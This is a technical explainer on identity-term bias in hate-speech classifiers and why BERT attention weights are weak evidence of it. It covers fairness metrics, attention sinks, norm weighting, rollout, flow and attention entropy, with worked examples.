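# Attention weights as evidence of bias in text classifiers

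## Identity-term bias and how it is measured

Classifiers of toxic and hateful language give a comment a score, usually a probability, which a website can use to hide the comment or pass it to a moderator. These classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences that mention a social group. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the error with the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which a classifier may mark as hate speech only because it contains the words "Muslim" and "woman".

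Recorded errors are similar to that illustrative sentence. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) lists mistakes that BERT, a widely used language model from Google, made after training on online comments. BERT flagged "men and women are segregated in mosques" and a comment from a man who wrote that he was gay and open to a chat. Slides on the site of Data Council, a data engineering conference, show a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a one-line definition of a Muslim.

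The usual explanation for identity-term bias is that the model gives too much attention to the group word, and Zhao and colleagues summarize earlier research this way. Models such as BERT compute numbers called attention weights, which anyone with access to the model can print as a table or heat map. Finding the highest weight on "Muslim" does not settle whether the explanation is right, for reasons that depend on how the bias arises and what an attention weight is.

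### Where the bias comes from

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "woman", "gay" or "Muslim". A classifier has identity-term bias if it tends to judge otherwise equivalent texts differently because of the identity term they contain. The definition goes back to *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds toxicity classifiers. They called a model biased if it performed better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others.

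Dixon and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and noticed that it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They traced the error to word frequencies in the data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Out of every 10,000 comments, roughly 960 were toxic, and about 29 of the 50 comments containing "gay" were among them. A comment containing "gay" was therefore more likely than not to be toxic. The skew was milder for "Muslim", which appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, while "heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments than in comments overall.

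A network that learns to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity will be right on most training examples that contain the word. It could learn to tell insults from self-descriptions, but so few of these examples are harmless that it makes hardly any errors that training would correct. Comment length made the problem worse, since toxic comments tend to be short and so are many harmless statements about identity.

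In much of the later research the skew is stronger because of how researchers collect hate speech. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Annotators would have to read an enormous number of harmless posts to find a few thousand hateful ones, so dataset builders search for keywords or for topics that attract abuse. *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung, 2020) gives examples of these search terms, including "migrant", "invasion", "woman" and "asylum seekers". Searching for a group's name finds abusive posts that contain it but leaves out most of the ordinary conversation that uses the same word. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the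 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

Classifiers can overfit in the same way to words unrelated to identity. Another dataset, the most widely used by researchers at the time, contained many tweets about whether women should comment on football. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that 5% or less were. When a classifier overfits to identity terms, it harms particular groups of people.

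The harmless comments in a dataset can also be skewed towards certain topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that those in the Wikipedia data lean towards topics specific to that platform, which presumably leaves few harmless remarks about religion or sexuality for a classifier to learn from. Older datasets also remain in use. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which compares hate speech detection across languages, uses public datasets from roughly 2016 to 2023, most of them from Twitter.

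Attention may carry identity-term bias through a BERT model, but it can't be the origin of the bias, because classifiers without attention show it too. The classifiers of Dixon and colleagues were convolutional networks, an older design that slides a small filter along the text and doesn't use the transformer's attention mechanism. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found the same bias in an even simpler model, a logistic regression over word counts. They trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention social groups. It flagged about 24% of the articles as hateful, and a BERT model with the same training flagged about 22%.

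### How a BERT-type classifier works

BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Google trained it on a large body of general text, and developers adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled examples, which here are comments marked "hateful" or "not hateful".

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special token called [CLS] at the start and another called [SEP] at the end. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the standard version of BERT, and each layer updates every vector using information from the others. The classifier applies a linear formula to the final [CLS] vector alone to compute the probability that the text is hateful, so "Muslim" can affect the prediction only by changing that vector as it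 passes through the layers.

Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. A layer contains several attention heads (again twelve in standard BERT), which work side by side with separate learned settings. For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a short vector. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first takes from the second; the value is what it takes. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys in K, the values in V, and d the length of a key, the head computes

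softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one number for each pair of tokens, which is larger when the pair's query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights.

Suppose, for example, that [CLS] has matching scores of 16 with "Muslim", 8 with "woman" and 0 with "agree", that we ignore all other tokens, and that d is 64, as in standard BERT. Dividing the scores by √d = 8 gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the three words' value vectors in those proportions. The layer combines the result with the output of the other heads, adds the previous vector for [CLS], and passes the sum through a small network.

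An attention map is a table or picture of these weights for one head, or averaged over several. Standard BERT produces 144 maps for every text, one per head. The weights in a row always add up to 1, so some token has to get the largest weight even if nothing in the sentence matters much. The weights also have no sign. The 0.67 on "Muslim" is the share of that word's value vector in the mixture. Whether the toxicity score goes up, goes down or stays the same depends on what that vector contains and what later layers do to it.

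### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who looks at such a map and concludes that "the classifier is biased against Muslims because it attends too much to the word" has made three claims at once:

1. The word "Muslim" receives much attention.
2. The word "Muslim" drives the prediction, so that the score would change if the word were different or absent.
3. The predictions are unfair to Muslims: texts that mention them get worse scores, or more wrong ones, than equivalent texts about other groups.

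Attention to an identity term, the term's influence on the prediction, and unfairness between groups each require separate evidence. An attention map directly shows only how much attention the model gives the term. Finding out whether the term drives the prediction requires changing the input and observing the output, or tracing the computation by some other method. Establishing unfairness requires comparing predictions across groups, and an attention map of a single sentence doesn't contain that comparison.

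The literature blurs these distinctions, partly through its vocabulary. Kennedy and colleagues call hate speech models "over-attentive" to group words, a phrase later papers repeat, but they mean "attention" in the everyday sense. Kennedy and colleagues' evidence for BERT comes from a form of occlusion, which masks a word and records how the prediction changes. Attanasio and colleagues do mean attention weights, and their remedy, a training penalty on narrowly concentrated attention, assumes that the weights are closely related to what drives the prediction.

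A classifier can also be right to rely on a word. "They should all be deported" is hateful or harmless depending on who "they" are. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 group words from the training and test texts, BERT wrongly labeled fewer *New York Times* articles as hateful, but it detected only 60% of the hateful Gab posts instead of 67%. Reliance on a word can also be improper without being unequal. A classifier that added 0.4 to the toxicity score whenever a text mentioned any religion would be relying on words it should mostly disregard, but it would treat Muslims, Christians and Jews the same way.

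Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model's scores from unfairness in how the scores are used. A site that deletes every high-scoring comment will silence people who write about being gay. If the site instead uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, those writers may see their comments published sooner than everyone else's. If it then publishes all comments in one batch, the bias may not harm any writer. The measures that follow concern the model's predictions. How much those predictions harm a group depends on the system that uses them, which has to be examined separately.

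### Error rates and rankings on template test sets

Comparing groups fairly requires texts that differ only in the group word. Ordinary comments rarely come in such sets, so researchers create them. Dixon and colleagues wrote short templates, some harmless ("I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ⟨identity⟩"), and filled the gaps from a list of about fifty identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences equally often, so any difference in the results between "gay" and "straight" must come from the terms. Attanasio and colleagues use this set and smaller English and Italian sets about women.

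The simplest measures on such a set count errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts that it lets through. Writing FPRₜ for the rate among texts with the term t, Dixon and colleagues add up the deviations from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

false negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

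Both sums are zero when every term has the same error rates. After the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, the false positive sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 and the false negative sum from 36.73 to 30.73. Fifty-odd rates between 0 and 1 cannot differ by 74 in total, so the published figures presumably pool the ten training runs of each model, and only the relative change means much. Each sum also grows with the number of terms, so sums from studies that use different term lists cannot be compared.

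Error rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text, and a different threshold can change the picture completely. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore built measures on the ranking of the scores. Their starting point is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. A value of 1 means perfect order, and 0.5 is what coin tosses would achieve. Let G⁻ and G⁺ be the harmless and the toxic texts that mention a group, and B⁻ and B⁺ the harmless and toxic texts of the background, which do not mention it. Then

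subgroup AUC = AUC(G⁻, G⁺)

BPSN AUC = AUC(G⁻, B⁺)

BNSP AUC = AUC(B⁻, G⁺)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". It drops when harmless texts about the group score as high as toxic texts about other things, which is the complaint about "As a Muslim woman, I agree". BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") drops when abuse of the group scores as low as harmless texts about other things, so that attacks on its members go undetected.

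The subgroup AUC can be badly misleading on its own. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, Jigsaw's public moderation service: the original and a later one that Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. In the original version, "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, close to perfect, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. The classifier could tell harmless from toxic sentences that contained the word, but it gave them all such high scores that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

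| Identity term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative average equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| black | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.94 → 0.98 | −0.26 → −0.17 |

*Template results of Borkan and colleagues for the original and the later version of the Perspective toxicity classifier.*

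The last column gives the equality gap, a more sensitive measure that compares harmless texts about the group with harmless texts from the background. It equals ½ minus the probability that the background text has the higher score. Zero means no shift, and 0.5 means that the group's harmless texts always score higher. The later version's AUCs suggest that the bias is nearly gone, but the equality gap has barely changed for "gay" and has grown for "black". Harmless sentences with these words still score higher than other harmless sentences, though mostly no longer high enough to overtake toxic ones. This matters little to a site that deletes only the worst comments, but rather more to one that sorts all comments by score.

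Such measures produce one number per group, and people who have to rank models want a single figure. Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, follow a public competition in combining the groups with a power mean,

M = ((1/N) Σₛ mₛᵖ)^(1/p)

where mₛ is the value for group s and N the number of groups. With a negative exponent p the worst-served groups dominate the result, which is the point of the exercise. (Kumar and Kumar print p = 5, which would favour the best-served groups; a minus sign has probably gone missing.) The separate values are more informative anyway. Averaged over four of their models on real comments, the subgroup AUC was 0.96 for Christians and 0.95 for women, against 0.86 both for Black people and for gay and lesbian people.

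### Scores under swapped terms

All the measures so far need labels, because they compare a classifier's output with the correct answer. Demographic parity needs no labels and requires a classifier to flag texts about every group at the same rate. This is a poor standard for natural comments because the groups attract different amounts of abuse. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality, so a classifier that made no errors on this data would violate parity.

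Parity becomes a sensible test after a counterfactual swap, which replaces one identity term with another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Take n texts, produce a version of each for every group, and write xᵢ(g) for text i with the term of group g. With p for the toxicity probability and τ for the threshold, the rate for the group is

R(g) = (1/n) × the number of texts with p(xᵢ(g)) ≥ τ

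and the parity gap is the difference between the largest and the smallest R(g). Every group now appears in the same texts, so different amounts of real abuse can no longer explain a gap.

A rate describes a whole set of texts. For a single text, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compute the individual unfairness, which is the distance between the model's probability for the text as written and its average probability for the versions about the other groups:

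IU(x) = |p(x) − the mean of p(x(g′)) over all other groups g′|

They use the probability of whichever class the model predicted. With two classes the toxicity probability gives the same result.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a harmless sentence a toxicity score of 0.81 with "Muslim", 0.22 with "Christian" and 0.30 with "Jewish". At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag only the "Muslim" version. If the original sentence contained "Muslim", the other two scores average (0.22 + 0.30)/2 = 0.26, and the individual unfairness is |0.81 − 0.26| = 0.55. This value depends on which term the original contained. If it was "Christian", the same three scores would give |0.22 − 0.555| = 0.335.

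The formula can also miss bias because it averages the scores of the swapped texts before taking the distance, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. A text that scores 0.50 as written, and 0.20 and 0.80 after the two swaps, has an individual unfairness of zero even though the model treats the groups differently. Checking the separate scores reveals these differences and requires no extra computation.

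Swapping identity terms is a valid test only if the new sentence is equivalent to the original. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in "Muslims fast during Ramadan" makes the sentence false. Much abuse relies on a prejudice about one group, so naming a different group can remove the insult. In such cases, a change in the score may be correct.

The measures can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues tested BERT on comments about race before and after training it on additional copies of the comments with swapped terms. The average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the summed gap in false positive rates between Black and white people rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in false negative rates rose from 10 to 18. Another debiasing method brought the gap in accuracy down to zero, but only because differences of 3.90 points in false positive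 rates and 7.98 points in false negative rates offset each other. A good result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair, and it is weaker still if the researcher chose the measure after seeing the results.

The problem also occurs in generative models, which Wang and colleagues asked to judge the comments without any task-specific training. Qwen3-8B had an average individual unfairness of 3.27 points for race, 3.40 for gender and 4.74 for religion, compared with 3.17, 0.66 and 1.27 for BERT.

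### What templates leave out

Templates are precise because they are simple, but they test only the words on a predefined list. Borkan and colleagues point to expressions such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which refer to a group without using any of the usual terms. To catch these, they had crowd workers label the groups mentioned in 450,000 real comments. Both versions of the Perspective classifier showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, with larger differences between groups. The groups that did worst were broadly the same, so the templates had identified the right groups but understated the bias. The real comments also showed that the extra training data had helped mainly with short comments, which Jigsaw had concentrated on. The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths, which a test set of one-line templates could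 not have shown.

The toxic templates are also crude. "I hate all ⟨identity⟩" is obviously abusive, whereas much real abuse contains no abusive word. Wiegand and colleagues quote a tweet whose author claims never to have had an intelligent conversation with a woman. A classifier may flag every toxic template and still miss sentences like this, so a high BNSP AUC on templates is weak evidence that the classifier protects a group from abuse.

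A bad result on templates can mislead in the other direction. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT to detect misogyny in Italian tweets. It did well on ordinary test tweets, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 84% for the hateful class. On the templates, its average subgroup AUC was 47%, no better than chance, and the other two AUCs were practically the same. They attribute low scores on such sets to a failure to generalise, which seems right. These scores are harder to interpret as bias against particular terms, because a classifier that ranks one term's sentences too high should show a gap between the three AUCs. There was no such gap here, and the model failed on template sentences in general.

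Bias can also be measured on real text, but this has its own difficulties. The *New York Times* articles that Kennedy and colleagues used are natural prose and need no annotators, but they can reveal only false positives and are very different from the posts a moderator sees. Results on labelled comments depend on the labels, and the annotators may share the bias being tested. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that commonly used evaluation sets are so skewed that nobody knows how well hate speech detectors work in practice. To find out, they assembled a representative sample of one day on Twitter.

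## Extracting attention and deciding what counts as too much

If tests of this kind show that a classifier is biased, someone may suspect its attention. The weights are easy to get in Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library for models such as BERT, where the setting output_attentions=True makes the model return them with its prediction. The model should be in evaluation mode, because in training mode BERT randomly sets some weights to zero. "As a Muslim woman, I agree" has nine tokens, counting the comma, [CLS] and [SEP], so each of the 144 maps holds 81 weights, for a total of 11,664. To claim that "Muslim" gets too much attention, one has to reduce these weights to a single number and compare it with another number, and the conclusion can depend heavily on how one does either step.

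### From 144 maps to one number

The direction of attention is probably the most consequential choice. In a map whose rows show the attention each token gives, the [CLS] row shows how much [CLS] attends to every word. The column under "Muslim" shows how much each token attends to that word, and people usually report the column's average. The "Muslim" row shows how much that word attends to the others, which does not measure how much attention it receives.

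The classifier computes its probability from the final [CLS] vector alone, so only the [CLS] row of a last-layer map can affect the prediction. The other rows update vectors that the classifier never uses, so an average of the "Muslim" column in that layer consists mostly of irrelevant numbers. In earlier layers the column does matter. For example, "Muslim" may change the vector of "woman" in layer 3, and [CLS] may pick up that change from "woman" in layer 7.

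The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A last-layer map is close to the prediction, but by then the vector at the position of "Muslim" has taken in information from other tokens eleven times, so attention to it is not just attention to that word. A first-layer map shows attention to the words themselves, but eleven more layers follow before the prediction. Attention in the last layer may also be too diffuse to single out particular words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, before any training for classification. In the last layer, [CLS] spread its attention about as broadly as if it were divided evenly among 49 tokens.

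Heads differ even more than layers do. Clark and colleagues found four heads that give, on average, over half of their attention to the previous token, and five that give over half to the next one. Most words will get a large weight from a neighbour in one of these heads, so the maximum over all heads and rows is close to useless. The mean can hide a large weight. If one head gives "Muslim" 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.05 each, the mean is only 0.12. The mean also counts all heads equally, although some change the [CLS] vector far more than others.

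BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into several tokens, which affects about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data. For these words, Clark and colleagues add up the attention that the pieces receive and average the attention that the pieces give, so that every word still gives out a total of 1. If the two pieces of an identity term receive 0.09 and 0.06, the word receives 0.15, whereas averaging them would give 0.075. Adding up makes sense for a question about the whole word, but it favours split words over unsplit ones, so two groups' terms may differ in attention only because the tokenizer splits one of them.

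Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, counted the ways to combine attention heads and layers and read word scores from the resulting matrix. In standard BERT, one can average the heads, multiply them or pick one of the 12, which makes 14 options. There are 14 options for layers too. They then list four ways to read scores from the matrix: the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column, and the mean or the maximum of each word's column. This gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible scores for every word in a text.

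Studies usually average the [CLS] row over all heads and layers. Mylonas and colleagues checked which option agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. Averaging over layers was best in 36% of cases, averaging over heads in 27%, and the [CLS] row in 43%. The [CLS] column was best in 24%, which is odd because its weights control how much information passes from [CLS] to the words, not from the words to [CLS]. Attention weights can evidently agree with annotators without directly affecting the prediction.

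Mylonas and colleagues also had a program pick the best of the 784 ways of extracting attention for each text, using a score for how well the word weights match the change in the prediction when words are replaced. On hateful and normal posts from Twitter and Gab, this raised BERT's score from 0.455 with the usual choice to 0.528. The program selected by that same score, so a gain was guaranteed. Agreement with the annotators barely changed, from 0.366 to 0.369.

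A search like this is risky when the analyst already suspects a particular word. In a text of eight words, chance alone would put any given word at the top of about 98 of the 784 rankings. Analysts should fix the layer, head and direction before they look at the map, or confirm their findings on new texts. A result that holds only for head 7 of layer 9 may be real, but it needs much better evidence than one that holds for most reasonable choices.

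### Attention sinks

In many BERT attention maps, [SEP] receives the largest weights. Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to it. Each passage contained [SEP] twice, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64 of the total, or less than 2%. Heads in early layers tended to attend to [CLS] instead, and those in late layers to periods and commas.

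Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The researchers doubt that [SEP] gathers a summary of the text for other tokens to read, because it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP], and so collects almost nothing from the text. They also computed gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's output. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small. The output was BERT's guess at masked words, so anyone who studies a toxicity classifier should repeat the check with the toxicity score.

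Researchers now call such a token, which receives much attention but contributes little content, an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in nearly every kind of transformer, including image models, where they fall on patches of background. In large language models the sink is mostly the first token. The leading explanation, which is close to Clark and colleagues' suggestion, is that the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute learns to put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Experiments that relax this constraint support the explanation. One variant of softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1 cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

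Su and colleagues also report gaps in the explanation, mainly that nobody knows how training makes these value vectors so small. Other researchers think of a sink as a constant that the model adds to every token's update, or as a fixed point of reference for the other vectors. Sinks can also matter to the whole model. When researchers removed 3 of the 6,144 expert subnetworks in a Qwen model, the sinks collapsed and the output became repetitive and uninformative. Leaving [SEP] out of a map therefore makes the other weights readable, but doesn't imply that the model could work without it.

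The survey gives a numerical rule for spotting sinks, which does not carry over to BERT. A token j counts as a sink if

Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ > τ × (the average of this sum over all tokens)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j, and τ is a large number such as 1,000. Each row of A adds up to 1, so the average on the right is exactly 1 and the sum on the left cannot exceed the number of tokens. Standard BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and at τ = 1,000 nothing in it could ever qualify.

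An example with invented numbers shows how a sink can affect a claim about bias. Take the eight-word sentence "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread for the street", and suppose that in some head [CLS] gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink, [SEP], 0.15 to "Muslim", 0.25 to the other seven words combined, and none to itself. Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the rest raises the share of "Muslim" from 0.15, which looks small beside 0.60, to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. That is three times the 0.125 that each of the eight words would get from an even spread.

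Rescaling can also exaggerate how much attention a word receives. If [CLS] had given 0.98 of its attention to [SEP], 0.0075 to "Muslim" and 0.0125 to the rest, the share of "Muslim" would again be 0.375, even though the head gives almost no attention to any word. Researchers who drop the sinks should report how much attention the sinks received.

### Weighting attention by the length of the vectors

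A less drastic remedy keeps [SEP] in the map and corrects for what it contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the weighted sum that each head computes:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. This method measures token j's contribution by the length (norm) of its term in the sum, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, which is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ).

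In the invented sentence, suppose the vector of [SEP] has length 0.2 and that of "Muslim" has length 2.0. Multiplied by their attention weights, the vectors have lengths 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 for [SEP] and 0.15 × 2.0 = 0.30 for "Muslim". [SEP] has four times the attention weight of "Muslim", but "Muslim" contributes a vector 2.5 times as long.

Real differences in length can be that large, but most are smaller. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same pretrained BERT and the Wikipedia passages of Clark and colleagues. In a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average, but in one head of layer 2 the longest vector was thirteen times as long as the shortest. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors, and the two mostly cancelled each other out. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Norm weighting therefore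 corrects the large error about special tokens but may change the order of ordinary words much less.

They also found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), so frequent words such as "the" contribute less even when BERT attends to them. An identity term is usually rarer than the function words around it, so it will often score higher than they do on this measure, even in an unbiased model.

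Like an attention weight, a vector's length has no sign, so it can't show that two vectors of length 0.30 cancel out when they point in opposite directions. The measure also leaves out the small network that follows the attention step. It shows how much a word adds to a vector in one layer, which is more than a raw weight shows, but it doesn't show the word's effect on the prediction.

Long texts raise a further problem for raw weights. Mylonas and colleagues cite a finding that if a text has more tokens than a key has dimensions (64 in standard BERT), the output no longer uniquely determines the weights. Different mixtures of so many value vectors can give the same result in so few dimensions. Two maps of a long comment could then differ, one with a dark square under "Muslim" and one without, although the head produces the same output.

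### Rollout and flow

All these measures look at one layer at a time, or average over layers as if they worked side by side. In fact each layer works on the output of the one below. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back through the stack to the words. Both begin with the average over heads and make room for the residual connection, the step that adds a token's previous vector to the new one. If W is the averaged attention matrix of a layer and I the identity matrix, which stands for each token keeping what it had, the adjusted matrix is

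A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout then multiplies the adjusted matrices of all layers, from the last down to the first:

R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ … A⁽¹⁾

The [CLS] row of R has one score for each input token, and the scores add up to 1. Matrix multiplication is equivalent to following every path from a word to [CLS], multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. A made-up model with two layers and three tokens can show how this can reverse the ranking of the words.

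| Attention given by | to [CLS] | to "Muslim" | to "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], layer 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| [CLS], layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "Muslim", layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "agree", layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the last layer [CLS] gives "agree" six times as much attention as "Muslim". But in layer 1 the vector of "agree" took most of its attention from "Muslim". With the residual connection, the [CLS] row of layer 2 becomes 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, and the "Muslim" column of layer 1 becomes 0.20, 0.90 and 0.35. The rollout score of "Muslim" is

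0.65 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.28

and the same sum for "agree" gives 0.25. "Muslim" is now slightly ahead, largely because of what reached [CLS] by way of "agree" and through the attention that [CLS] itself gave in layer 1.

Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow from each word to [CLS]. In the small example this gives 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55 for "Muslim" and 0.45 for "agree". Flow scores need not add up to 1, and they tend to be similar for all the important words, whereas rollout gives sharper differences. The running time of flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long takes sixteen times as long to process. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, rules flow out for large language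 models for this reason.

Both methods simplify heavily, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge. The factor of 0.5 treats every layer as keeping half of the old vector, whatever the lengths of the two parts. Neither method uses the value vectors, so a sink such as [SEP] keeps the full weight that Kobayashi and colleagues found misleading. Both methods also omit the small network in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of rollout in regression models, states that "influence" in its results means influence according to the rollout formula, not the exact change in the model's internal vectors.

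For work on bias, the most serious omission from rollout and flow is the classifier's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, points out that the scores are not specific to a class. Like a raw weight, a score of 0.28 for "Muslim" does not show whether the word pushes the text towards "hateful" or away from it. How far rollout and flow improve on raw attention seems to vary with the model. In Abnar and Zuidema's small grammar model, they matched other measures of importance much more closely than raw attention did, but in a sentiment classifier they were hardly any closer. Whether high scores accompany biased predictions has to be measured directly, as Wang and colleagues did for input-based explanations.

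### Attention entropy

Instead of asking how much attention a word receives, some researchers ask how widely it spreads its own. If token i gives the weights aᵢ₁ to aᵢₙ to the n tokens of a text, its attention entropy is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all of a token's attention goes to one token, and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the attention is spread evenly over n tokens. In the invented sentence about the neighbour, the attention from [CLS] has an entropy of 1.42 nats, compared with 2.20 for an even spread over nine tokens.

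Entropy computed from the [CLS] row describes how [CLS] distributes its attention. Computing the entropy of "Muslim" requires the row for "Muslim", and how a word distributes its attention is independent of how much it receives. "Muslim" could receive more attention than any other word and still spread its own evenly, which would give it the highest possible entropy, or it could receive almost none and attend only to itself.

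The literature's wording makes it easy to miss the difference between the attention a word gives and the attention it receives. Attanasio and colleagues base their training penalty on the entropy of the attention a word gives, yet they want to keep "over-attentioned" words from deciding the outcome. Most readers will take that term to mean words that receive too much attention.

Low entropy is plausibly connected to bias. Attanasio and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless sentence in which "Girl" attends almost only to itself. Its vector then takes in little from the rest of the sentence and reaches the later layers much the same in a compliment as in an insult. If [CLS] relies on that vector, the classifier will treat the two alike, but entropy doesn't measure whether [CLS] relies on it. Entropy can also be low for reasons unrelated to bias. For example, a word that gives 95% of its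 attention to [SEP] has very low entropy in a head that is probably idle.

Entropy is also ambiguous because Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over heads before they compute it. A word can seem to use a broad context when each head gives all its weight to a single, different word. For example, if one head puts all of a word's attention on its left neighbour and another puts all of it on the right, each head has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

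Attanasio and colleagues used entropy to search for words that a classifier had overfitted to. They ran ordinary fine-tuned BERT classifiers on the classifiers' own training data, averaged each word's entropy over all the texts that contained it, and listed the ten words with the lowest averages, leaving out words that appeared in less than 1% of texts. When a word was split into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' entropies.

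The lists mix slurs with ordinary words. The English misogyny list contains "girls", "stupid", "shut" and "trying" among sexual insults. The list for a dataset about many groups consists largely of ethnic and homophobic slurs but also contains "okay" and "shut". The Italian list includes the words for "piece", "nice" and "beautiful". Neutral identity terms, which identity-term bias mainly concerns, are nearly absent. The lists include "girls" but not "woman", "gay" or "Muslim".

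Many of the listed terms occur almost only in hateful texts (the figure for "shut" is 96%), and the authors conclude that BERT learns such words with a narrow context. They also warn that the lists may omit harmful terms and include harmless ones, and that nobody should treat them as complete or build a model on them alone. They recommend the lists as a starting point for debugging, which seems a fair assessment.

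Their printed formula gives another reason for caution. After averaging the weights over heads, it applies softmax a second time:

aᵢⱼ = exp(a′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a′ᵢₖ)

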